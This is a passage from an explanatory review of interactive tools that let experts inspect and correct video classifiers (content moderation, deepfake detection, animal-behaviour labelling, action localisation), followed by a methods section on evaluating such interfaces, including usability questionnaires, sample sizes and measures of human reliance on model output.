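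One 40-minute recording of a video game crowded VideoModerator's frame view because its many virtual settings produced a large number of groups. Volunteers reviewing this recording took longer with VideoModerator than with the basic tool, but they were more accurate because the risk information helped them find the violations. One volunteer suggested letting users merge similar scenes, which would reduce the clutter without removing the warnings.

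The company's original tool applied this principle more strictly, leaving out the models' scores because its designers assumed that moderators would work faster with less to read. The pilot and the laboratory study both suggest that some extra information is worth the time it takes to read. Neither study compared versions with different amounts of information, so they don't show how much is best.

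Forensic examiners have to account for the whole face in court, so they also need a way to restore whatever the interface has filtered out, including signs that a video is genuine.

### Direct the search or leave it open?

VideoModerator directs people to suspicious moments, so it depends on models that catch nearly every violation. In a test on about 100,000 livestreams, the filter that selects videos for review found 99.5% of those with abusive speech or explicit images. The models that identify particular risks averaged only 33.2% accuracy for audio and 35% for video. The company accepted this because it would rather have people check many harmless videos than let a violation through.

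False warnings take time to dismiss. In the laboratory study, the models had flagged one normal video. Volunteers using VideoModerator spent longer on it than those using the basic tool, because they had to consider whether the warning was correct. The two groups were about equally accurate.

In Track Xplorer, the analyst decides which tracks to compare and which passages to play. DETOXER displays error rates to suggest where to begin, but users can open the videos in any order, and some of the students did. Experienced professionals may also want to choose how they search. *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026) describes a tool that combines footage from several robots with maps, timelines and written summaries. The participants, who had at least five years of experience in the field, completed three investigative tasks, including finding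 footage of a fight on a campus bridge. They used the tool's features in different combinations and orders.

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (2026), a survey of such tools, describes a closely related open research question, whether people who label data should see the model's predictions first. Seeing the predictions may bias them, but without the predictions they may waste effort on easy cases.

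The best choice probably depends on how much footage there is. Moderators who review thousands of clips a day can't search each one without help, so they have to accept some direction and some errors. An examiner with a ten-second disputed fragment can watch it several times and write down anything suspicious before turning on the model's warnings. This would leave a record of which observations came before the model's output and which came after.

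## How does an expert's correction change the model?

Some expert corrections affect only the video under review, while others change how the model scores videos that nobody has opened yet. The table orders five kinds of correction by how much a single action can change.

| Correction | What the expert changes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a decision | The verdict on one clip or video | Nothing in the model |
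| Relabelling | A label in the training data | Potentially any score, after retraining |
| Moving a time boundary | The start or end of one action | Similar actions, if the tool spreads the correction, and the retrained model |
| Writing a labelling rule | The pattern that stands for a class | The labels of many videos at once, and the retrained model |
| Editing a prototype | An example that the model compares with every clip | Potentially every clip's score, within seconds |

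Not every tool lets users make such changes. *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* covers 184 papers from a visualisation conference between 2016 and 2025. In 60.3% of them, users made concrete changes through the tool. In 12.5%, they made changes outside it, for instance by writing code. Another 12% only described changes that users might make, and 15.2% reported none. Among tools for steering a model's development, the most common change was adjusting training settings, which requires knowledge of machine learning rather than of the footage.

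### Overriding one decision

If an examiner concludes that a video is authentic although DPNet scores it as manipulated, the examiner can say so in the report and explain why. This does not change the detector, so the laboratory can still rely on its earlier tests. However, if compression caused the error, the detector may repeat it on the next compressed video.

Software can also store the examiner's verdict as a label for later training, which turns the override into a relabelling. A forensic laboratory would need to control this step, because a wrong verdict in one case could affect the detector's scores in later cases.

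### Relabelling and retraining

In DeepEthogram, a 2021 program by Bohnslav and colleagues, correcting a label in the training set changes the model only when its networks are retrained. A biologist first marks every frame of some training videos for each behaviour. The program uses these labels to train one network on still images and another on optical flow. A third network combines their results over a longer stretch of video, so events from a few seconds earlier can influence the label for the current frame. After training, the program can label the remaining videos.

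Bohnslav and colleagues report over 90% accuracy on single frames in videos of mice and flies, similar to expert human labellers. A few minutes of examples of a behaviour were enough to get good results. But the biologist still has to label whole training videos, including many frames that do little to improve the model.

In *active learning*, the software reduces this work by choosing which examples a person should label next. *ABEL* (Ritchie, George and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from September, describes a program that does this for rodent behaviour. The program cuts videos into half-second clips and computes about 2,080 measurements for each, based on the animal's posture, the image and the animal's position relative to zones the biologist has marked. After the biologist labels a first set of clips, the program trains a separate classifier for each behaviour, scores the unlabelled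 clips and presents another batch to label, 20 by default.

ABEL prioritises clips whose classification is uncertain and clips that probably contain the behaviour. If the grooming classifier gives two clips probabilities of 0.02 and 0.51, the biologist's label for the second will usually improve the model more. ABEL also brings back some clips that the biologist has already labelled. A clip labelled "not grooming" moves up the list if the model still gives it a grooming probability above 0.6, because either the model or the label is wrong.

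Ritchie and colleagues tested ABEL on 45 behaviours in eight types of experiment. Labelling took 19.5 hours in total and covered about 8% of the available video. They measured accuracy with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between missed behaviours and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The mean was 0.90 (range 0.60 to 0.99), or 0.80 when they limited training to 250 positive clips per behaviour.

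ABEL reduced reviewing most for rare behaviours. Finding enough examples took about a sixth of the reviewing needed with randomly chosen clips, and a tenth of that needed with whole videos. The comparison with whole videos is an estimate that assumes 4 seconds per clip and whole videos played at normal speed. In practice, the median decision took 1 second. The preprint also mentions an 85% reduction in labelling, but that result is for A-SOiD, the earlier tool whose approach ABEL uses.

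ABEL includes a tool called Essence Extractor, which looks for features that a few example clips share and other clips lack. With a limit of 25 clips, it found 1.55 times as many positive clips as active learning, but with a limit of 300, active learning found 1.36 times as many as Essence Extractor. Selecting clips from a UMAP plot did worse than the better of these two methods at both limits. For rare behaviours, the preprint's discussion claims that Essence Extractor reduces labelling effort 1.85-fold compared with active learning, but its results show no significant difference (p = 0.76).

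High agreement can also hide a consistent error. In one experiment on anxiety, three people and ABEL measured what share of mice's looks over the edge of a raised maze came from a protected position. ABEL ranked the ten mice much as the people did, and its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with their average, but its scores were about 11 percentage points lower. The people differed from one another by only 0.6 to 4.7 points. A biologist who compared ABEL's scores for one group of mice with a person's scores for another could mistake ABEL's lower scores for an effect of treatment.

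One researcher supplied all the training labels, so the models may have learned that person's habits. The main accuracy figures also come from clips that this researcher had reviewed. The software had selected many of those clips, so the models might do better or worse on ordinary footage.

A biologist can change ABEL's results without relabelling anything. By default, the program discards bouts shorter than six frames and joins bouts separated by three frames or fewer. At 30 frames a second, two bouts of grooming a tenth of a second apart count as one. Changing this setting can alter the number of bouts in every recording without changing the classifier.

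### Moving a time boundary

Marking exactly when an action begins and ends takes much longer than naming it, because the annotator has to move back and forth through the video. With *single-frame supervision*, the annotator marks and labels just one frame per action, which can be done in a single viewing with occasional pauses. The model then has to estimate the boundaries, and its estimates are often poor.

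*Enhancing Single-Frame Supervision for Better Temporal Action Localization* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents ActLocalizer, a tool that lets users correct a few action boundaries and spreads the corrections to similar actions. It first aligns two actions by pairing frames that look alike, and the pairs must stay in order. Otherwise, it could match the upward half of one pull-up with the downward half of another, since their frames look much the same. It can leave background frames unmatched. Users can drag two frames together to require a match, or apart to forbid one.

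ActLocalizer then adjusts the predictions for all frames to make this cost as small as possible:

cost = Σ zᵢⱼ‖Fᵢ − Fⱼ‖² + α Σ δᵢ‖Fᵢ − Gᵢ‖² + β Σ min(‖Fᵢ − Fᵢᶜ‖², τ)

Fᵢ is the prediction for frame i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the program has aligned frames i and j and 0 otherwise. The first sum penalises different predictions for aligned frames. The second sum keeps predictions close to the user's labels, where Gᵢ is the label for frame i and δᵢ is 1 only for labelled frames. The third sum compares each frame's prediction with Fᵢᶜ, the prediction for the nearest labelled frame in the same video. The limit τ keeps this penalty small for background frames, which should differ from a nearby action. The weights α and β balance the sums.

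Suppose a frame from the run-up to a high jump is aligned with two frames from other jumps, whose predictions for "high jump" are 0.2 and 0.4. If the program uses only the first sum and holds those two values fixed, the best prediction for the frame is their average, 0.3. A user then moves a boundary so that the frame with 0.2 falls inside its jump, which raises its value to 1. The best prediction for the aligned frame becomes 0.7. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would now label that frame as part of a high jump, even though the user never opened its video.

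Two machine-learning researchers used ActLocalizer on 1,135 actions from seven athletics events. One of them noticed that the model was missing the run-up in many high jumps, because all the labelled frames he examined showed the take-off or the flight. After he corrected the boundaries of one jump, the program found more of the run-up in similar jumps. It confused the run-up with the athlete's preparation in some of these jumps, so he corrected those alignments too.

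ActLocalizer's developers measured accuracy with *mean average precision*, which measures how well a model finds actions with the right label and approximately the right boundaries. This score rose from 47.47% to 58.29% after the researchers spent 0.99 hours correcting 34 boundaries and 211 alignments. The developers estimated that correcting the model's most uncertain actions without the tool would take 4.49 hours and 113 boundary corrections to reach 57.11%, so the tool would save 78% of the time.

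That estimate assumes the ordinary method takes about 2.4 minutes per boundary, but nobody timed it. If annotators needed only 32 seconds per boundary, the saving would disappear.

A separate experiment without users isolated the benefit of spreading corrections by giving the program the true boundaries of some actions. The table shows mean average precision, in percent, on two collections of videos.

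| Videos | Share of actions with boundaries | Without spreading | With spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUMOS14 (sports) | 2% | 41.60 | 42.70 |
| THUMOS14 (sports) | 20% | 42.75 | 43.49 |
| BEOID (everyday tasks) | 2% | 31.48 | 32.51 |
| BEOID (everyday tasks) | 20% | 32.33 | 33.36 |

The gains were only about one percentage point, but spreading the boundaries of 2% of the actions helped about as much as providing boundaries for 20% without spreading them. The gain in the case study was much larger, partly because the researchers chose what to correct, worked on the alignments and covered a narrower range of actions.

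All four machine-learning researchers whom Chen and colleagues interviewed liked the tool, and one praised its recommendations for boundaries that were hard to place. Another thought practitioners would learn it quickly because it required no knowledge of the model, but he had only seen an introduction to it. In the case study, the developers operated the software while the two researchers told them what to do. These comments show that the display made sense to specialists, but not that a sports analyst or a clinician could use it alone.

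### Writing a labelling rule

A labelling rule lets an expert describe what a class looks like and apply the description to many videos. VideoPro builds these rules from *events*, short actions that a program can detect, such as smiling or looking away. It converts each video into a sequence of events and finds sequences that occur often. The user can turn one of these sequences, called a *template*, into a rule.

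In one case, the task was to judge how engaged students were in online classes. Teachers helped define seven events. The program found that all labelled videos in which a student moved closer to the screen, smiled and then looked at the centre were classed as "highly engaged". The user watched some of these videos, retrieved unlabelled ones with a similar pattern, and gave them all the same label at once.

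To find similar videos, VideoPro combines two measures:

similarity = w × event similarity + (1 − w) × embedding similarity

If two videos have an event similarity of 0.9 and an embedding similarity of 0.5, and the user sets w to 0.75, their combined similarity is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80. A higher w gives more weight to the order of events and less to the general appearance of the videos.

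The model started with 1,182 labelled training videos, and another 4,014 had no labels. The table shows how the results on 592 test videos changed as the user added labels and retrained the model. The class columns show accuracy in percent, and the last column shows the overall F1 score.

| Stage | Highly disengaged | Disengaged | Engaged | Highly engaged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 47.62 | 49.31 | 76.82 | 43.42 | 66.78 |
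| After round 1 | 40.21 | 53.17 | 79.11 | 35.78 | 69.82 |
| After round 2 | 47.45 | 49.04 | 78.29 | 41.43 | 70.12 |
| After round 10 | 55.36 | 54.07 | 80.14 | 49.64 | 75.43 |

In the first round, the user tried to help the model distinguish disengaged students from engaged ones. Both classes improved, but accuracy on the other two classes fell by more than seven points. In the second round, the user added examples of those other two classes, and accuracy for disengaged students fell to slightly below its starting point. An expert who looked only at the class being corrected would have missed the drop in accuracy on the others.

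The user added 452 labels in an hour. *VideoPro* compares this with active learning, which needed 2,081 labels to reach nearly the same F1 score. It estimates that active learning would take 17.3 hours at 30 seconds per label, the average for teachers using a company's existing tool. At that speed, the 452 labels would have taken 3.8 hours, so much of the saving came from labelling videos in groups. But a user who checks only a few videos in a group can mislabel the rest.

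A sports researcher tried VideoPro on ten actions, including the high jump and the javelin throw. After he added 304 labels in half an hour, the model's F1 score rose from 82.69% to 93.98%. Active learning needed 496 labels and an estimated 0.8 hours. The researcher was a co-author of the paper and had helped design the system, so other users may be slower.

The sports researcher thought the tool helped with analysing tactics, because the order of events determines the type of tactic. Three machine-learning practitioners from the wider project also tried it and called it easy to use, though they needed time to understand the video-labelling view. One pointed out that users have to resolve conflicts between labels by hand. This could become a burden with many rules, since one video may match templates for two classes.

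### Editing a prototype

ProtoExplorer lets an expert change the examples that DPNet uses for its decisions. After a deletion or replacement, the software has to fit the weights in the last layer again, because training chose them for the old set of prototypes. Training the whole network again would take too long for interactive use, so de Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues save two kinds of intermediate result from the original training:

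- The encoder's output for each clip, a grid of 256 cells with 256 numbers each, describes the clip before any comparison with prototypes.
- The 40 similarities for each clip record how well each prototype matched its best cell.

To delete one of the 40 prototypes, the software drops its similarity from every clip's list and refits the last layer's weights with the remaining 39. To replace a prototype, it compares the new one with the 256 stored cells of each clip, keeps the highest similarity, and refits the weights. In both cases, the encoder doesn't have to process the videos again. Refitting is quick because the last layer has only 80 weights, one per prototype for each of the two classes.

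In the first version of ProtoExplorer, experts waited 60 to 120 seconds to test an edited model, and the software didn't refit the weights. The current version refits and tests the model in less than a second after a deletion and in a few seconds after a replacement. It does this before the expert confirms the edit, and marks improvements in the confusion matrix in green and declines in red.

In the earlier example with four prototypes, deleting the flickering-chin prototype cuts the "manipulated" score from 4.0 to 0.4 and the probability to about 17%. The new probability is not meaningful as a prediction, because the remaining weights were trained with the deleted prototype still in the model.

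Refitting could increase the weight of the smeared-teeth prototype, the only one left for "manipulated". The disputed clip's similarity to this prototype is only 0.5, so the weight would have to rise from 0.8 to 8.0 to bring the clip's score back to 4.0. Another clip with a similarity of 1.5 would then receive 12 points from the prototype instead of 1.2. Refitting selects weights that work well across all the training clips, so the disputed clip's probability could fall between the values these two weights would give, or outside them.

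Deleting a near-duplicate is much safer. Suppose two almost identical prototypes each have a similarity of 0.9 to a clip and a weight of 0.5. Together they contribute 0.9 points. If the expert deletes one and refitting raises the other's weight to 1.0, the contribution stays the same. The examiner has one fewer prototype to read, and the detector works almost as well as before.

Forensic experts agreed that duplicate prototypes should be removed. One expert replaced three near-identical prototypes with more varied ones, and accuracy rose slightly. The hands-on sessions took place before the designers added refitting, so the new prototypes probably inherited the weights of the old ones. This makes the result encouraging, but it comes from one set of edits to one model, and a slight rise in accuracy could be due to chance.

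### Earlier and alternative ways to edit prototypes

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, an early model that allowed this kind of correction. It classifies sequences such as vehicle fault records, heart signals and customer reviews. It represents each whole sequence by one embedding and compares that with prototypes, instead of comparing parts of a clip. The similarity is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the sequence's embedding and the prototype's.

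In one example, a review praises a restaurant's pizza but complains about very slow service. Its similarity is 0.69 to a prototype about good food and terrible service (weight 2.1 for "negative") and 0.30 to a prototype about slow service (weight 1.1 for "negative"). Together, the two prototypes contribute 0.69 × 2.1 + 0.30 × 1.1 = 1.78 points to "negative".

ProSeNet can shorten a prototype to the part of a training sequence that matters most. Experts can revise the prototypes or supply their own, and the model then keeps them as it trains. Ming and colleagues report that users could make the model easier to interpret this way without reducing its performance. They tested this with online workers and customer reviews. Most people can judge whether a phrase expresses a complaint, but a forensic examiner reviewing a prototype from a deepfake must judge movement as well as appearance.

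ProtoSteer, published in 2020, brought prototypes for the same type of model into a visual analytics interface. De Leeuw den Bouter and colleagues found no other such interface for a prototype-based neural network in two surveys of the field. ProtoViewer, also from 2020, takes a trained network and builds a second model from prototypes to imitate it. This works with many existing networks, but the prototypes are only in the second model, so a user who finds a bad one has to change the original network's settings and hope that retraining removes the problem.

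ProtoPNet already included an automatic step that removes prototypes showing only background. Such a step can process many prototypes quickly, but it applies one fixed criterion. A forensic expert might also delete a prototype that shows a face, because the flaw in it is too vague to explain to a court.

### What editing can't repair

ProtoExplorer leaves the encoder unchanged, so an edit can't make the encoder represent new kinds of flaw, and it can't remove a shortcut that the encoder has learned, such as recognising compression.

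Retraining a model after an edit can restore a shortcut that the edit removed. In their stop-sign experiment, Gautam and colleagues deleted two prototypes that responded to the yellow square, but retraining the last layer undid most of the effect. A laboratory could check an edit to a deepfake detector by compressing genuine videos and seeing whether their "manipulated" scores still rise.

Experts can only correct what they notice, so their edits probably wouldn't remove a shortcut like the compression traces in the bird experiment. Similarly, ABEL can't learn a behaviour that the biologist hasn't thought to name, although it has separate tools for finding recurring movements without labels.

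Repeated testing can also make useless edits look good. ProtoExplorer tests each edit on videos that the detector didn't see in training, but the expert uses the results to decide which edits to keep. Suppose each edit changes the decision on 10 of 200 test videos and is equally likely to fix or break each one. An edit has about a 17% chance of fixing at least seven of the ten, which raises accuracy by two percentage points or more. If the expert tries ten such independent edits, there is an 85% chance that at least one will look this good, even though none improves the detector on new videos.

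VideoPro has the same problem, since its users looked at test results to decide which classes needed more labels and when to stop. It is safer to choose edits using one set of videos and test the model on a second set only after the edits are final. For a forensic laboratory, the second set should include compressed videos from sources that don't appear in the training data, because disputed videos are often like this.

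## How do researchers test whether an interface is useful?

Calling a tool like ProtoExplorer useful can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: that experts can operate it, that it helps them understand the classifier, that they judge videos more accurately with it, or that the classifier works better after they have corrected it.

| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
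|---|---|---|
| People can operate the tool | Users complete set tasks without help | The designers complete the tasks themselves |
| People understand the model better | Users predict what the model will do with new videos, or explain errors whose cause the researchers know | Users say they understand it |
| People judge cases better | Users give more correct verdicts on videos of known origin than they do without the tool | Users agree with the model more often |
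| The corrected model performs better | The model makes fewer errors on videos that played no part in choosing the corrections | The expert prefers the new prototypes |

A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. Participants in Davoodi and colleagues' study could usually predict ProtoPNet's decisions, but someone who can predict a deepfake detector's verdict may still be unable to tell when the verdict is wrong.

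### Interviews, think-aloud sessions and case studies

Researchers can interview people about their work or about a tool they have tried. An examiner, for example, can explain what a court expects, which designers couldn't learn by recording mouse clicks. Interviews are poor evidence of how accurate people's judgements are, because people often don't know which ones were wrong. They may also be too polite to criticize a tool if the interviewer built it.

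In a *think-aloud session*, users say what they are thinking while they work with the tool. This can reveal mistakes that users would not report because they don't recognise them. For example, if an examiner says that the detector must be reliable because the two classes are far apart on a UMAP plot, the remark shows that the plot misled them. Talking takes time, so these sessions are a poor guide to how fast people normally work. Some researchers have users act out an invented case to make the session more realistic.

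Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) ran a common kind of small study to test the tool they present in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*. The tool groups similar decision trees to help explain random forests, which are classifiers made up of many such trees. Two experts who had not helped develop the tool practised on data about penguins, then did six tasks with data about types of glass, such as finding the class that the model misclassified most often.

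Both experts did well on the first three tasks. When they had to explain why the model misclassified one type of glass, they found several possible factors but weren't sure they had enough information. The less experienced expert could not judge how well the groups represented the whole forest. Both struggled at first to understand how the tool formed the groups, and both had trouble reading exact numbers from a small chart.

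These observations showed the designers what to fix, but not whether the experts understood the forest better than they would have with another tool, because the study had no comparison. Sondag and colleagues call the participants domain experts, but describe their experience with machine learning, not any knowledge of glass.

Designers can also make a session easier than real work. *RAGExplorer* (2026) describes a tool for comparing AI systems that look up documents before they answer. Four experts tried it, two of whom had helped the designers decide what it should do. After a 15-minute introduction, they spent half an hour exploring the tool, guided by two analyses the designers had prepared. A session like this can show that experts can follow the designers' reasoning, but not that they would have found the same patterns alone.

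A *case study* describes one analysis in detail, including the displays used and the conclusions the analyst reached. The analyst may be an outside expert, the designer or both together. Sondag and colleagues wrote their own, using the same glass data. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman (2023) compare such evidence to an existence proof. It shows that the tool can help at least once, but showing that it usually helps requires many cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it. Subramonyam and Hullman add that papers rarely mention how long the designers searched for a successful example.

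Researchers can avoid overstating the results of a small expert study by saying what the study was for. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for examining weather-related predictions. Three experts each tried the tool in one think-aloud interview. The paper describes the results as initial feedback and proposes long-term case studies as the next step.

### How the questionnaires work

The *System Usability Scale* (SUS) has ten statements, which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, for example that the system was easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, for example that it was too complex. Each answer is worth 0 to 4 points, calculated as the answer minus 1 for favourable statements and 5 minus the answer for unfavourable ones. Researchers add up the points and multiply by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. A user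 who answers 4 to every favourable statement and 2 to every unfavourable one gets 3 points per statement, for a score of 30 × 2.5 = 75.

Researchers usually compare the score, which is not a percentage, with an average of about 68 from earlier studies of many kinds of product. The statements don't measure whether the user reached the right conclusion, so a deepfake detector with a simple screen could get a high score even if its verdicts were no better than chance.

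*ICE-T* is a questionnaire for visualisations, and its name stands for insight, confidence, essence and time. Users rate 21 statements from 1 to 7, on matters such as whether the display helps them discover something, trust the data, grasp the overall picture and find answers quickly. Researchers average the answers within each of the four parts, then average the parts to get an overall score. ICE-T is closer to the purpose of visual analytics than SUS, but it still records opinions, so a user who has drawn a false conclusion from a plot may give it a high rating for insight.

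Two experts rated Sondag and colleagues' tool, giving it SUS scores of 70 and 82.5 and ICE-T scores of 6.02 and 5.65. The paper concludes that the participants found it usable and useful. This is a fair description of their opinions, but we can learn almost nothing about other users from two people. The average SUS score is 76.25, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 156, which is wider than the 0–100 scale.

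### How many people are enough?

A handful of users can be enough to find faults in an interface. If a problem affects a share p of users, the probability that at least one of n users runs into it is:

probability = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a test with five users, a problem that affects 30% of people has an 83% chance of appearing (1 − 0.7⁵). For a problem that affects 10% of people, the chance is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), and researchers would need 16 users to raise it above 80%. The formula assumes that the participants resemble the eventual users, but five computer science students may never run into a problem that troubles most forensic examiners.

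If every examiner in a small study reads a display correctly, researchers cannot conclude that misreadings are rare. Even if 45% of all examiners would misread the display, there is a 5% chance that five randomly chosen examiners would all read it correctly (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Measuring an improvement in accuracy takes many more observations. Suppose examiners judge 70% of videos correctly without a tool and 80% with it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% *power*, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The approximate number of judgements they need in each condition is:

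n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Smaller improvements require many more judgements to detect. For example, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 judgements per condition.

These judgements must be independent. If 29 examiners each judge ten videos, they produce 290 judgements, but each person's judgements are correlated because a skilled examiner will tend to be right on most of the ten. Researchers can allow for this by multiplying the required number of judgements by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgements. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each condition needs about 550 judgements, or 55 examiners. Researchers also need a good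 variety of videos, because a difficult video can mislead everyone who sees it.

Few specialised laboratories could provide 55 examiners for each condition. Researchers can reduce the number needed by having each examiner work both with and without the tool, which removes much of the effect of individual skill from the comparison.

Researchers can measure precisely how well a corrected detector performs by testing it on a large set of videos. But if only one expert made the corrections, the researchers still don't know whether another expert's corrections would help.

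### Comparing two interfaces on one task

In an *error-finding task*, users try to find as many faults as they can in a fixed time. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) used such a task to compare two interfaces for checking explanations written by AI. The material consisted of pictures, questions about them, a vision-language model's answers and explanations, and three automated quality scores for each explanation.

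Participants looked for faulty explanations and for scores that seemed wrong. In one example, the model's answer was that a cow and a sheep have a symbiotic relationship, when the correct answer was that they compete. The explanation still got full marks on one of the automated scores because it mentioned both animals.

The 16 participants had experience with machine learning, and 12 of them were PhD students. They spent ten minutes with each of two interfaces. ExCritique, the interface being tested, had a map of the examples, charts of the scores and filters that updated the displays. The other resembled a spreadsheet. It contained the same types of information, but participants could only sort the examples and open them one by one.

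This was a sensible baseline because any difference should come from the interactive displays, not from extra information. Hossain and colleagues also varied which interface participants used first and which of two datasets they saw with it, so neither practice nor an easier dataset would consistently favour one interface.

| Average per participant | ExCritique | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Examples examined | 6.25 | 5.56 |
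| Possible problems flagged | 2.44 | 1.69 |
| SUS score | 69.69 | 72.50 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 26.98 | 27.76 |

Participants flagged 0.75 more problems when they used ExCritique (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.47). This difference is statistically significant (p = .04), but the true gain could be close to zero. The difference in the number of examples examined could easily be due to chance (p = .312).

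The usability scores, however, slightly favored the spreadsheet. If Hossain and colleagues had used only SUS, they might have concluded that the spreadsheet was at least as good. Some participants found ExCritique's map cluttered and needed time to learn the quality measures.

The paper acknowledges that nobody checked whether the flagged problems were real. An interface that led people to reject sound explanations would also do well on this measure. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting known errors. Suppose they plant 20, and a user flags 12 examples, 9 of which contain planted errors. The user has found 45% of the planted errors, and at most a quarter of the flags are false alarms. The other three examples could contain errors the researchers hadn't noticed, so someone should check them.

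With ExCritique, participants also reported a better understanding than with the baseline of both the quality of the explanations (median 6.5 versus 5.5 out of 7, p = .015) and the automated scores (6.0 versus 5.5, p = .011). These were two of five questions, and asking more questions makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. A common correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of questions, and neither result meets the resulting limit of .01. The paper describes these comparisons as exploratory.

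Hossain and colleagues expect ExCritique's advantage to grow as people get used to it, but they would need a longer study to test this. Designers of video tools could copy this set-up, but the result may not apply to experts examining footage.

Such a test is difficult to design for a whole visual analytics system because, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Complex Cognition*, the goals of an analysis are often vague and people reach them in different ways. Forcing everyone to follow the same steps makes the experiment easier to interpret but may prevent some people from working as they normally would. Zhang suggests testing a system's most important tools on smaller tasks. For ProtoExplorer, researchers could measure how accurately examiners locate altered frames with and without the list of prototypes.

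### Separating the prediction from the explanation

Suppose examiners judge 70% of videos correctly on their own and 78% with ProtoExplorer. The improvement may come from the prototypes and relevance maps, or just from seeing the detector's prediction. A *three-condition design* can separate these effects. Examiners judge some videos alone, some with the prediction, and some with the prediction and its explanation. The table shows two possible results, in percent correct.

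| Condition | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 70 | 70 |
| Expert with prediction | 78 | 72 |
| Expert with prediction and explanation | 78 | 78 |

The explanation added nothing in result A but accounted for six of the eight points in result B. Without the middle condition, both results would show the same eight-point improvement.

The researchers should also report the detector's accuracy alone, so that readers can see whether the examiners improved on it. If the detector is right 80% of the time, the examiners in both results would have done better by accepting its every verdict, though that might still be unacceptable in court.

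An examiner can't judge the same video in all three conditions, because they would remember it. Researchers can divide the videos into three sets and rotate the sets through the conditions so that every video appears equally often in each. They could add a fourth condition with an explanation taken from an unrelated video. If it helped as much as the real one, the benefit would have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as the extra time examiners spent looking.

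Researchers also have to decide when the examiner sees the model's output. In a *sequential* procedure, the examiner judges the video, sees the output and then gives a final answer, so researchers can see who changed their mind. But people who have already given an answer may be less willing to change it. In a *concurrent* procedure, the examiner sees the video and the output together. This may be closer to ordinary use, but it leaves no record of what the examiner would have decided alone.

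### Why total accuracy is not enough

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, an attitude towards a system, from *reliance*, what people do with its advice. Someone with no time to check may follow a detector they distrust, so a questionnaire about trust can't replace a record of decisions. *Overreliance* means accepting the model's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right.

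Two people can be equally accurate but rely on a classifier in very different ways. Suppose a detector labels 100 videos as real or fake and is right on 80. Because there are only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong label gives the right one.

| | Examiner A | Examiner B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% (72 of 80) | 95% (76 of 80) |
| Wrong answers rejected | 40% (8 of 20) | 20% (4 of 20) |
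| Total correct | 80 | 80 |

Both examiners are right on 80% of the videos, the same as the detector alone. But examiner A accepts only 12 of the detector's 20 errors, while B accepts 16. A also rejects eight of the detector's correct answers, while B rejects four. A laboratory that wants an examiner to catch the detector's errors might prefer A, while a platform that wants few correct answers overturned might prefer B.

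A more accurate model is harder for reviewers to improve on. If a model is right 80% of the time and a reviewer rejects 5% of its right answers, the reviewer must also reject 20% of its wrong answers to match the model's accuracy. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer must reject 95% of its wrong answers.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for measuring reliance from people's initial and final answers. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched to the model's answer, as a share of the cases where they were wrong at first and the model was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their own answer, as a share of the cases where they were right at first and the model was wrong.

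For example, an examiner might initially disagree with the detector on 30 videos. The detector is right on 20 of them, and the examiner switches to its answer on 15 of those, so relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. The examiner is right on the other ten and keeps the original answer on four, so relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. A simpler measure, the *switch fraction*, counts all 21 switches and gives 21/30, or 0.70. It does not distinguish the 15 switches that corrected an error from the six that introduced one.

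*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies skip these measures and test only whether people do better with AI than alone. That comparison is useful to an organisation deciding whether to introduce a tool, but a designer can't tell from it whether to make the model's errors more visible or its correct results more convincing.

To measure overreliance, researchers need enough videos that the model gets wrong. Detecting a difference between rejecting 40% and 20% of wrong answers takes about 80 judgements of wrong answers per condition, by the same formula as before. If the model is right 80% of the time, that means about 400 judgements per condition. Researchers can include a higher proportion of errors than would normally occur, but participants may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at work.

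### Tests in everyday work

A *field trial* tests a tool while people use it in their jobs, with real deadlines and interruptions. It can show whether they still open the explanations after the first week, which an hour-long laboratory study can't. The pilot of VideoModerator's timeline was a field trial. Assigning moderators at random to the new tool or the old one would have made its results much more convincing.

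In forensic work, researchers may never learn whether a disputed video was authentic. They can measure how long a review takes and how often two examiners agree, but examiners will also agree if they both follow the same misleading score. To measure accuracy, a laboratory could mix videos of known origin into the examiners' ordinary work, as long as these test videos never enter a real case file.

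### What researchers usually measure

Most published evaluations of visual analytics tools rely on case studies and opinions. Zhang examined 230 papers on visual analytics systems from 2007 to 2021. About 48% used case studies, about 32% used interviews, and fewer than 7% used experiments. Zhang's preliminary results for later years are similar.

Subramonyam and Hullman looked closely at 52 papers on visualisation for machine learning, including the ProtoSteer paper. A paper could use several types of evidence.

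| Type of evidence | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Case study or usage scenario | 100% |
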